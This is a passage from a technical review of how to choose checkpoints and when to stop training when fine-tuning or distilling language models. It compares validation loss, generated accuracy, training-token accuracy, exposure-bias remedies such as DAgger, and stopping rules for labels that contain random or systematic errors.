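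As the number of passes increased, Olmo3-7B's training loss fell towards zero and its loss on 1,000 held-out traces rose substantially, which usually indicates overfitting, but its accuracy more than doubled. The table shows average accuracy on the three tests for runs of 51,200 updates. The figures in brackets are training-token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training labels that the student ranks as the most probable next token.

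| Passes | Distinct traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
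| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Each row is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the table does not compare checkpoints within a run. The number of distinct traces also changes with the number of passes. But a developer who used validation loss to choose among the Olmo3-7B runs would favour those with the fewest passes, which were the least accurate. Learning rate can't explain this result, because Kopiczko and colleagues tuned it on the run with a single pass. Much of the gain from repetition came from students learning to finish their reasoning and give an answer, and repetition still helped when every training trace ended in a wrong answer.

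They propose training-token accuracy, measured on a fixed sample of 200 training examples, as a stopping signal. A developer keeps adding passes over the training data while this accuracy rises and stops when the student has nearly memorised the labels. The signal shows fairly well when further training stops helping. Olmo3-7B improved by only 0.4 points after reaching 98.0% training-token accuracy, Qwen3-8B did best at 97.7%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B, which memorised faster, did best at 96.1%.

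The exact threshold matters, though, because going from 8 passes to 16 raised Qwen3-4B's token accuracy from 96.1% to 99.9% but lowered its accuracy on the tests by 3.4 points. Once the student has memorised everything, token accuracy stays at 100%, so it can't be used to detect further damage. Between 32 and 128 passes, Qwen3-8B lost another 5.8 points on the tests and Qwen3-4B lost 10.5. Like validation loss, token accuracy doesn't measure whether the labeller was right.

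### Where validation loss has been a better guide

Baral and colleagues' mathematics student model performed slightly better when training stopped at the lowest validation loss than when it continued for five times as long. Using training-token accuracy to decide when to stop would probably have led to longer training, because the model had not yet memorised its training solutions when validation loss was lowest. The result is weak evidence that extra epochs do not always help, because the comparison includes only one long run.

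Validation loss may also be a good sign of when to stop fine-tuning if more training will follow. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Acikgoz, Li and colleagues used SFT as a warm-up before on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies a training signal for every token. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct solutions from Qwen3-14B for between 25 and 348 steps, then put each version through distillation. Final accuracy was 30.9% after a 25-step warm-up and 35.1% to 35.4% after 75 to 150 steps. Longer warm-ups added little. The validation loss first levelled off near step 100.

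A developer who had stopped at that plateau would have saved up to about 250 steps and lost almost nothing. But Acikgoz and colleagues noticed the match only afterwards and for one pair of models, so they recommend the plateau as a point to check whether more SFT still helps. They also wanted a student that would benefit from the next stage, distillation, rather than a finished model, and in their experiments the more accurate student was not always the one that benefited. One student prepared with reinforcement learning fell from 38.5% to 28.4% accuracy during distillation.

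Selecting a checkpoint by loss is easiest to justify when users need the student's probabilities themselves. Suppose a model forecasts whether customers will cancel a subscription, and 80% of customers with a certain history do. If the validation labels record what the customers did, a student minimizes expected loss by assigning these customers an 80% probability of cancelling. Selecting the less certain student was a fault in the earlier example with answers A and B, but it is correct for forecasting.

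Classification is closer to this case than free text is, because a classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Apicella and colleagues, 2026), which Chang and colleagues review, favours loss as the criterion for smaller classifiers. Early stopping can also help when the training labels contain many random errors, as in the earlier image experiments. However, the lowest-loss rule can still hurt a language model when its answers are short. The rule lost nearly a point on Chang and colleagues' commonsense tasks, most of which ask the student to choose among a few options.

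### What each way of choosing costs

| Way of choosing | Text the checkpoints must generate | Labels needed for the choice | When the developer can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | None | Complete held-out labels | During the run |
| Generated accuracy | An answer to every held-out question | Reference answers, or a judge or program that can grade | During the run |
| Checkpoint agreement | An answer to every held-out question | None | After the run |
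| Training-token accuracy | None | Training labels only | During the run |
| Last checkpoint | None | None | Before the run |

Measuring generated accuracy can take little work for short tasks, but the work grows quickly for agents. Kaur and colleagues needed 1,500 graded answers for 15 checkpoints, less than twice the number needed for one AlpacaEval 2.0 evaluation. Besides HotpotQA, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* covers ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which an episode can last 50 steps. The team saved 16 checkpoints per run and had each play 768 episodes, a total of 12,288 episodes to choose one checkpoint. All 15 selected checkpoints fell between epochs 5 and 8 of an eight-epoch schedule.

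Agreement doesn't need reference answers, but it still needs generated ones. The developer must also store every checkpoint until the run ends, so the rule can't be used to stop a run early. It works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, and if most checkpoints share a mistake, those that avoid it score lower. In the mathematics runs, agreement did at least as well as generated accuracy without using any labels. But with 305 validation questions and 11 checkpoints, either rule needs 3,355 generated answers per run, and neither produced a clear gain over the last checkpoint.

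Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work and frees the held-out examples for training. Sometimes it is also the only practical option. The team behind the agent study had no program that could check solutions to the command-line training problems, so they trained for seven epochs and kept the final weights.

The developer must then decide in advance how long to train. The choice made little difference on HotpotQA, where the last checkpoints averaged 51.4% after three epochs, 51.8% after five and 52.3% after seven. It mattered far more for Qwen3-4B in the repetition experiment, where accuracy fell from 29.1% with eight passes to 12.4% with 128. To find out how much the length matters, a developer has to train for at least two lengths and compare the finished students' answers.

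## Why validation loss and task performance come apart

Most of the experiments in which the lowest-loss rule did badly do not show why. Chang and colleagues did not look for a mechanism, and Kopiczko and colleagues looked but found none they considered definitive. Other research suggests four mechanisms. A few confident mistakes can raise the average loss. The right answer can become more likely relative to the alternatives even as its own probability falls. Most tokens in a long answer may have little bearing on whether it is right. Finally, the loss is never computed on text the student generated. All four mechanisms can operate in the same run, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

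### Confident mistakes

Every wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, but the loss on a question rises without limit as the probability the student assigns to the right answer falls. The loss is 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 3.9 at 2% and 9.2 at 0.01%.

| Checkpoint | Probability given to the right answer | Questions right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.45, 0.45 | 2 | 0.65 |
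| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02 | 3 | 0.99 |

The lowest-loss rule keeps A, although B answers more questions correctly. B's one mistake accounts for 3.91 of its total loss of 3.94.

The loss can also rise without any answer changing. A model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above one pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but leaves the options in the same order. If checkpoint A's logits were all multiplied by ten, its probabilities for the right answers would become 0.98, 0.98, 0.12 and 0.12. Its loss would rise from 0.65 to 1.08, but it would still get the same two questions right.

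Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, separate changes in the overall scale of the logits from changes in their relative sizes, since only the relative sizes affect predictions. As the scale grows, the loss on correctly classified examples shrinks towards zero while the loss on misclassified ones keeps rising. A student usually misclassifies more validation examples than training examples, so growing confidence alone can make validation loss diverge from training loss.

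*Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to choose which AI models should handle a request. Across 20 runs, validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5 and then rose, while the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, kept improving slightly and levelled off between epochs 7 and 12. The paper attributes this to the loss depending on the exact probabilities, whereas F1 depends only on whether each probability is above 0.5.

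*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning tended to make several language models overconfident in the text they generated. The probability the models assigned to their outputs often rose from one epoch to the next while the quality of those outputs fell. So a developer who sees validation loss rise can't assume the answers are still as good.

One remedy is to correct the student's confidence before comparing checkpoints. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) divide the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. (This division differs from the earlier one into the labeller's entropy and the student's divergence from the labeller.) When they trained an image classifier, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch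 with the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend fitting a single temperature to the validation set after each epoch, rescaling the logits by it, and comparing the resulting losses.

In the four-question example, the best temperature lowers A's loss only from 0.65 to 0.64 but lowers B's from 0.99 to 0.53, so the rule now keeps B. Berta and colleagues' method generally produced a lower test loss on images and larger tabular datasets, though its results were noisier on small datasets. They did not test it on language models.

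Overconfidence can raise the loss without making the answers worse, but it does not by itself explain why the answers improved in Kaur and colleagues' run, where the win rate nearly doubled. If the student always picks its most probable token, scaling up its logits makes it more confident but does not change its answers. If it samples its tokens, greater confidence means it picks fewer unlikely ones, which could help in the way Zhang and colleagues propose for self-labelled code.

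### Right options against wrong ones

If a model assigns probability to only two options, the probabilities sum to one, so the right answer can become less probable only if the wrong one becomes more probable. Written answers share the total probability with everything else the model might write, so right and wrong answers can become less probable together. A multiple-choice test scored by probability depends only on which option is most probable, so the loss on the right option can rise without lowering the score. For example, if that loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the loss on a wrong option rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the right option goes from being 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one to 4.5 times.

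Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, observed this pattern in a conventional one-billion-parameter language model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After validation loss reached its minimum, the average loss on the right options of multiple-choice tests rose, but the average loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening. This happened whether or not the training text resembled the validation text. Scores on such tests often kept improving too, although performance eventually declined in a run that repeated 0.5 billion tokens 192 times.

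The measurement is direct evidence that loss and ranking can diverge, but it comes from pretraining, where the model started from random weights and learned from web text without a labeller. The gap is also an average, so it could widen mainly on questions that the model already answered correctly. It is a reasonable guess that the same thing happens in a student fine-tuned on a labeller's answers, and a developer could check this with little compute. The check requires some wrong answers to compare with the right ones, but the student doesn't have to generate anything.

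### The few tokens that decide an answer

Validation loss gives every token the same weight, including those that only affect wording and style. If five tokens in a 200-token label determine whether the answer is right, those five get 2.5% of the label's weight in the loss.

| Checkpoint | Average loss on the 195 other tokens | Average loss on the 5 decisive tokens | Validation loss | Probability of all 5 decisive tokens |
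|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 14% |
| D | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 61% |

Checkpoint D is more than four times as likely as checkpoint C to produce the decisive tokens, given the rest of the label, but the lowest-loss rule keeps C because C predicts the labeller's phrasing slightly better.

The arithmetic is certain, but it is uncertain how often real runs look like this. Ni and colleagues hypothesize that overconfidence about "non-essential tokens" does little harm to the task as a whole. This fits their experiments on code, where benchmark scores declined later than expected from validation loss, but either of the previous two mechanisms would also fit those results.

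A more concrete case is the end marker, a special token that a model produces to stop writing. In a label of 5,000 tokens, it supplies 0.02% of the terms in the loss. Kopiczko and colleagues cut the model off after 30,000 tokens, and a trace without an ending usually contained no final answer to grade. Students that had seen each training trace once finished 24% of their test answers, compared with about 89% for students that had seen each trace 32 times. But Kopiczko and colleagues didn't measure how well students predicted the marker, and the students may instead have become better at keeping their reasoning on course until they reached an answer.

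Measuring the loss on decisive tokens separately would test the idea. This is straightforward for labels like Preply's, where a program can pick out the concept and the verdict. It works less well for reasoning traces, because the student predicts the final answer with the labeller's entire working in its context. That working may already contain the result, so a student that could never solve the problem might still predict the answer.

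### The labeller's text and the student's own

The same difficulty affects every token of the loss, because the student predicts each one from the labeller's text rather than its own. As a result, the student may handle a context badly if the labeller would not have produced it, a weakness known as exposure bias.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, shows how much damage this could do. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can add at most 1 to the cost, and the expert has one fixed choice in every situation. In situations that the expert's own choices lead to, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step. After its first departure, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered,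 and in the worst case it fails at every step from then on. A first departure at step t then costs up to T − t + 1, so

expected extra cost ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 1%, the limit is 12.75 failed steps at T = 50 and 50.5 at T = 100, about four times as many. If the learner recovered immediately from every mistake, it would fail only 0.5 steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

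We can estimate ε from held-out demonstrations, but not how well the student recovers from its errors. A student that errs at 2% of steps and always recovers immediately loses one step in 50 on average. It can lose far fewer steps than a student that errs half as often but never recovers, even though the second student would score better on the labeller's demonstrations.

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

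1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in those situations, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train on all the data collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This bound is linear in T if u stays small. If one wrong step can ruin the task even for the expert, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee applies to the best learner from the series, after enough rounds, and assumes that the expert is available in any situation the learner reaches and that the learner can fit the growing dataset with few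 errors.

Both results are upper limits, and neither predicts what a typical language model will do. They also fit agents better than ordinary text. An agent's wrong command is a recognisable mistake, but many next tokens are acceptable in ordinary text, so departing from the labeller's choice is often not a mistake.

### Evidence on exposure bias

Researchers sometimes cite exposure bias to explain why long training helps. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on competition mathematics and coding problems rose through the fifth epoch and levelled off in the sixth. They conclude that some "overfitting" may improve accuracy on long reasoning, probably because of exposure bias. This could be because a model that has learned the solutions more thoroughly makes fewer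 mistakes, and so spends less time in unfamiliar contexts.

Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they report no validation loss with these results. The students may instead have needed more weight updates. That seems less likely because accuracy levelled off at about the same epoch with a second dataset, which had nearly twice as many solutions per problem and therefore about twice as many training examples per epoch.

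A more direct test is to train students on situations they reached themselves. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* does this with one round of a DAgger-based method. The team trained a student on full demonstrations, let it attempt the training tasks, and had the labeller take over at a random step. They then retrained the original model on both the demonstrations and the labeller's continuations.

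On HotpotQA, continuations of up to two steps produced a student 0.50 points more accurate than the best one trained on full demonstrations alone, at 20% lower labelling cost. On command-line tasks, continuations of up to three steps gained 5.4 points at 83% lower cost, although the interval was wide, from 0.4 to 10.4. In ALFWorld, a household game, the gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance. Full demonstrations evidently leave out something useful, but the experiment does not show how much this omission explains the lowest-loss rule's shortfall on HotpotQA.

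*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, October 2026) separates two contexts that a student might write: the history of earlier steps and the beginning of the current step. The labeller was a copy of the student's starting model with extra written guidance about the task. In every condition, the student learned to match the labeller's token probabilities, which provide more information than SFT does. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B completed after training in four environments: questions answered with tools, office work, the household game and online shopping.

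| Earlier steps written by | Start of current step written by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Labeller | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Labeller | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Labeller | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Across three models and these four environments, training on student histories with steps written by the labeller gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases. Students trained only on contexts they had written themselves did worst in all 12. The student's histories were useful because they gave the labeller mistakes to correct. Between 83% and 85% of them contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of the labeller's histories.

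The labeller was less useful when the student also began the current step. When Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B's labeller continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56%. DAgger's guarantee depends on good labels in every state the learner reaches, and the labeller often could not provide them halfway through a bad command. Some of these contexts were still worth including. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mixture of all four kinds of context scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than student histories with labeller-written steps.

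Student histories had a modest advantage over text written entirely by the labeller (−0.6 to +3.9 points), so ordinary demonstrations stayed far from the theoretical worst case. The difference was larger when Gao and colleagues started the trained Qwen3-14B students partway through tasks that had already gone wrong. Students trained on student histories with labeller-written steps corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. Students trained on the labeller's histories did no better than those trained only on their own text, although they had done clearly better when starting tasks from the beginning.

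## Choosing a checkpoint when the validation labels contain the labeller's errors

Validation loss can mislead a developer even when every validation label is correct. Wrong validation labels add another problem, which remains even if the developer compares checkpoints by accuracy instead of loss.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation items with two possible answers each, and the labeller got 100 of them wrong. The developer is choosing between an early and a late checkpoint from the same run.

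| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled items | 860 | 890 |
| Right on the 100 mislabelled items | 60 | 10 |
| Right in total | 920 | 900 |
| Agrees with the label | 900 | 980 |

Because each item has only two possible answers, a student that answers a mislabelled item correctly disagrees with its label. The early checkpoint therefore agrees with 860 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, or 90% of the total, and the late checkpoint agrees with 890 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, or 98%. A developer who selects by agreement with the labels keeps the late checkpoint, even though it is less accurate.

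Between the two checkpoints, the student came to answer 30 more of the correctly labelled items correctly and to repeat the labeller's mistakes on 50 more of the mislabelled ones. Both changes raised its score. A student that answered every item correctly would score only 90%, so any higher score means that the student has repeated some of the labeller's mistakes. It can't have memorised them, because these items were not in the training set. To repeat 90 of the 100 mistakes, it must have learned a pattern that they follow.

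### When the errors are random

If the labeller's mistakes follow no pattern, the better checkpoint still scores better on average. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the exact relation between measured and true performance for the simplest kind of random error, in which a fraction η of the labels is wrong, every input is equally likely to be mislabelled, and each of the c − 1 wrong classes is equally likely.

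Let R be the student's true error rate. When the student is right, it disagrees with the label with probability η. When it is wrong, it disagrees unless the label happens to name the same wrong class, which has probability η/(c − 1). Adding the two cases gives

measured error = (1 − R)η + R(1 − η/(c − 1)) = R × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η.

With two classes and 10% errors, the measured error is 0.8R + 0.1. If the 100 mistakes in the example were random, the early checkpoint would agree with about 836 labels and the late one with about 820. Both scores are lower than the true ones, but the better checkpoint still scores higher.

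Random errors make the difference harder to detect. The two checkpoints are 2 points apart in true accuracy, but their measured accuracies are 1.6 points apart when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.4 points apart when 40% are. At 40%, the developer needs about 25 times as many validation items to detect the difference as with correct labels. The measured difference disappears when half the labels are wrong, or when 90% are wrong if there are ten classes.

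Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of error guarantees the right order for every dataset and every set of candidate models. They give a weaker guarantee for errors they call class-preserving, where the most probable label for each input is still the most probable true class. A labeller that calls a certain kind of wolf a dog 30% of the time meets this condition, but one that does so 60% of the time does not. If the condition holds and one of the candidates is the best possible classifier, that candidate has the lowest measured error. When two students are both imperfect, the worse one can still have the lower measured error.

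A language model sampled at temperature zero normally gives each input only one label. If that label is wrong, so is the most probable label, so strictly speaking a single mistake violates the condition. The mistakes may still be effectively random for the student if it cannot distinguish the inputs the labeller gets wrong from those it gets right.

### Artificial errors in image labels

Toner and Storkey tested the idea on ten image datasets with artificial label errors and trained networks with six loss functions on each. They compared three policies: stopping at the highest accuracy on validation labels with the same errors as the training labels, stopping at the highest accuracy on correct validation labels, and training to the end. In 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss, the first policy did at least as well as the second or their uncertainty ranges overlapped. On handwritten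 digits with symmetric errors and the usual loss, the three policies reached 88.4%, 88.3% and 34.2% accuracy.

The 93% comes from a generous criterion, with three runs per combination. In one case the averages were 53.9% and 75.1%, but the ranges overlap because the runs behind the lower average varied so much. Stopping early also didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training to the end beat both kinds of stopping with all six loss functions when the errors were asymmetric, meaning that some wrong classes were more likely than others.

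Toner and Storkey raised the error rate and compared early stopping on validation labels with errors to early stopping on correct ones. The two performed alike until the errors were no longer class-preserving, which happened at 33% for asymmetric errors on digits and at 90% for symmetric errors on pictures of clothing. Above those rates, stopping on labels with errors immediately gave worse results.

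Decision trees behaved differently when Toner and Storkey trained them at increasing depths on data in which 42% of labels had moved to one particular wrong class, so the errors were class-preserving. The depth with the highest accuracy on labels with these errors was 18 points less accurate on correct labels than the best depth. On the same data, a neural network's accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on both kinds of labels. Their theory does not explain why neural networks do so much better than it guarantees, and Toner and Storkey say the theory is incomplete.

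### Random errors and the lowest-loss rule

Toner and Storkey monitored accuracy, and their guarantee does not extend to loss. Write L(j) for the student's loss if the label is class j. Under the same random errors, its expected loss on an input is

(1 − cη/(c − 1)) × L(correct class) + (η/(c − 1)) × Σⱼ L(j).

The second term covers all the classes and is smallest when the student spreads its probability evenly, so it penalizes a confident student even if its confidence is justified. The table compares two students on questions with two answers.

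| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 95% | 92% |
| Probability it gives its own answer | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Loss on correct labels | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Agreement when 10% of labels are randomly wrong | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Loss when 10% of labels are randomly wrong | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The lowest-loss rule keeps student A, the more accurate one, when the labels are correct, but it keeps student B when the labels contain random errors, even though student A still agrees with more of them. Berta and colleagues recommend rescaling each student's confidence on the validation set before comparing losses. Here that would put student A ahead again, with a loss of 0.40 against student B's 0.45. It would not help in the opening example, where the wrong checkpoint also agrees with more of the labels.

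### Labels from rules

Results are much less reassuring for labels made by simple rules. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied eight English datasets for tasks such as classifying news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews and finding names. The training labels came from cheap sources such as keyword lists. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, in five ways, from plain fine-tuning to elaborate methods designed for unreliable labels.

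They then chose among the resulting models in three ways. The first used correct validation labels, the second used validation labels from the same cheap sources as the training labels, and the third used no validation, only five randomly drawn sets of training settings. They measured success as the student's relative improvement over the cheap labels.

Every method produced students more accurate than the noisy training labels when the validation labels were correct. When the validation labels were noisy too, the students were barely more accurate than the training labels and no better than students with randomly drawn settings. Zhu and colleagues used the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate as well as the stopping time, so these results don't isolate the effect of checkpoint choice.

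The gain was so small because choosing by validation labels that the rules produced favours the students that come closest to copying those rules. For example, a rule might mark every review containing "great" as positive, including those that say "not so great". A student that learned only to look for that word would agree with all the validation labels but be only as accurate as the rule.

### Labels from a weaker model

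In 2023, researchers at OpenAI ran a similar test with labels written by a model. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the same family, the students, on those labels. They measured performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over its labeller as a share of the gain an identical student makes when trained on correct labels. If the labeller scores 60%, the student 70% and the student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%.

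On 22 language classification tasks, choosing the best checkpoint with correct labels gave a typical PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than choosing it with the labeller's own labels. Using the labeller's labels therefore still improved PGR by roughly 5 points over the last checkpoint. In the example above, where the gap is 20 points of accuracy, 10 points of PGR would be 2 points of accuracy.

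Some of the advantage of correct labels may be luck, because the team chose the checkpoint with the same test labels they used to score it. Chang and colleagues' split test on mathematics questions showed how much this can inflate the chosen checkpoint's score. But the accuracy curves also suggest a real decline. When the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the labeller's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

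*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical study of weak labellers and stronger students, describes a similar pattern when data are plentiful. The student can surpass its labeller early in training, but in the paper's experiments its accuracy often fell later to the labeller's level or below.

### Why these results differ

In Toner and Storkey's main comparisons, the correct class was still the most common label for each kind of image, despite the errors. A network that learned to predict the labels therefore also learned to classify correctly, until it began to memorise individual mistakes. Memorising them did not help it predict the wrong labels in the validation set, so its accuracy on the validation labels fell at about the same time as its true accuracy. The developer could therefore use the fall in validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

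The errors of a keyword rule or a weak model are largely systematic, so a student that learns them in training also gets better at predicting the wrong labels in the validation set. Its agreement with the validation labels can then keep rising while its true accuracy falls. When the OpenAI team added artificial errors to the labels, students learned errors confined to the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's own errors, and mostly did not learn random errors.

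Labellers make both kinds of mistake, and a validation set that contains the labeller's errors can still show that a student has begun to memorise.

### Medical images

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with ten methods designed for wrong labels, using medical images with several kinds of label error. To make artificial errors more realistic, they trained a network on correct labels and drew each wrong label in proportion to the probability the network assigned to each wrong class. They also used datasets whose errors had arisen in practice.

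The table shows test accuracy for ordinary training. The middle column is for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation labels that contain errors. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest test accuracy, so its figure is a slight overestimate.

| Images and source of errors | Best checkpoint | Chosen on validation labels with errors | Average of last few epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
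| Blood cells, 20% artificial errors | 94.7% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Blood cells, 50% artificial errors | 75.2% | 75.2% | 63.8% |
| Blood cells, 90% artificial errors | 17.4% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Retinas, graded by community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from reports by a program | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

The first three rows fit Toner and Storkey's account. Cells still received wrong labels at random, and selecting with the unreliable labels gave nearly the best checkpoint at error rates up to 50%. At 90%, it gave a checkpoint worse than the last epochs. Selecting with the health workers' labels also recovered most of the accuracy that the network lost by training too long.

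On the chest X-rays, choosing by the extracted labels was worse than keeping a typical late checkpoint. The same happened with three of the ten special methods, and across all the methods the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best by 0 to 10.7 points. The errors of a program that reads reports may well be more systematic than those of a group of people, which would explain the result. But Ma and colleagues did not measure how systematic the errors were, and they added a systematic error of their own by treating every uncertain finding as absent.

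### Comparing labellers and comparing epochs

A developer often has to choose a labeller as well as a checkpoint. Lewis and Fu (2026) measured the effect of both choices in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*. They used small student models that predict the point a person in a video frame is looking at. They trained the same students on the same 361,045 examples, changing only the source of the labels, and scored them all against human annotation.

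The sources included Gaze-LLE, a model built for this task, and InternVL3, a general model that reads images and text. When InternVL3's prompt mentioned the position of another person's face, it answered with that position 93.4% of the time. Lewis and Fu therefore added a source that always copied the other person's position, and also ran InternVL3 without that position in the prompt.

The table gives the smaller student's average errors as distances on an image whose width and height are both scaled to 1. Always predicting the centre of the image gives an error of 0.294.

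| Source of labels | Error of the labels | Student's error, epoch chosen on its own labels | Student's error, epoch chosen on human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.114 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Copying the other person's position | 0.284 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| InternVL3 without the hint | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.308 |

Using human annotations to choose the epoch made no difference with good labels and little difference with most bad ones. It appeared to help most with InternVL3's labels, but the chosen checkpoints all came from the first epoch, when the students were still giving much the same answer for every image. These checkpoints were less accurate than a fixed guess at the centre. Trusted labels can lead to a useless checkpoint if the measure rewards cautious guessing, so Lewis and Fu recommend also reporting how widely the predictions vary.

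Replacing InternVL3's labels with Gaze-LLE's reduced the student's error from 0.333 to 0.204, about five times the improvement from using human annotation to choose epochs for the student trained on InternVL3's labels. The students' errors on their own validation labels would not have shown how much the label source mattered. By that measure, students trained on the copied positions and on InternVL3's labels had errors of 0.174 and 0.172, lower than the 0.210 of the student trained on human annotation. Against human annotation, their validation errors were 0.303 and 0.325.

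A developer could have found the better labellers before training. Across the ten sources other than human annotation, the error of the validation labels ranked the students' test errors almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Ten annotated video clips were enough to identify the two best labellers in 95% of 2,000 random draws, but not to determine which of those two was better. Lewis and Fu studied images and a numerical answer, so the correlation may be different for text. A developer working with text can still easily run the same check by marking a small sample of each labeller's output before training.

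### Stopping without any validation labels

Yuan and colleagues, whose image classifiers began to misclassify correctly labelled examples as they fitted wrong ones, turned that instability into a stopping rule called Label Wave. After each epoch, the developer counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

changes(t) = Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1)],

where ŷᵢ(t) is the network's prediction for example i after epoch t. The count falls while the network learns the regular patterns and rises when it starts to fit the mislabelled examples. The rule smooths the count over several epochs and keeps the checkpoint at its first minimum.

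On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, close to the best checkpoint's 81.8%. Stopping based on validation with unreliable labels reached 80.3% with 5% of the examples held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Part of Label Wave's advantage comes from training on every example, but its count of changed predictions also tracked test accuracy more closely than validation did when both used the same number of examples. In one test on news articles, Label Wave came within about half a point of the best checkpoint.

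The rule depends on the disturbance that wrong labels cause. Yuan and colleagues warn that it does not work when there are few or no errors, since the count may never rise. A regular mistake might also cause little disturbance, because the student can learn it along with everything else, although the rule did well with artificial errors that depended on the image. Fine-tuning runs for language models also often last only about three epochs, which leaves very few counts to compare. A developer could count changes more often, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

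### How many trusted labels a choice needs

Zhu and colleagues found that a small number of correct validation labels was usually enough. Accuracy improved as they added more, but the gains mostly levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for tasks that involve finding names. On film reviews, however, most methods kept improving.

They also found that the same labels were often more useful as training examples. Fine-tuning only on correct examples, as few as ten per class, beat one of the best methods for unreliable labels on three of four text classification datasets, even though that method also had thousands of unreliable labels and used the correct ones for validation.

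Thirty examples per class are enough to tell good training settings from bad ones, but not to tell two similar checkpoints apart. The checkpoints in the opening example must differ on at least 80 of the 1,000 items. If they differ on exactly 80, an estimate of their 2-point difference from a random sample of 60 trusted labels would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. The developer would need about 800 trusted labels for the difference to be twice its standard error.

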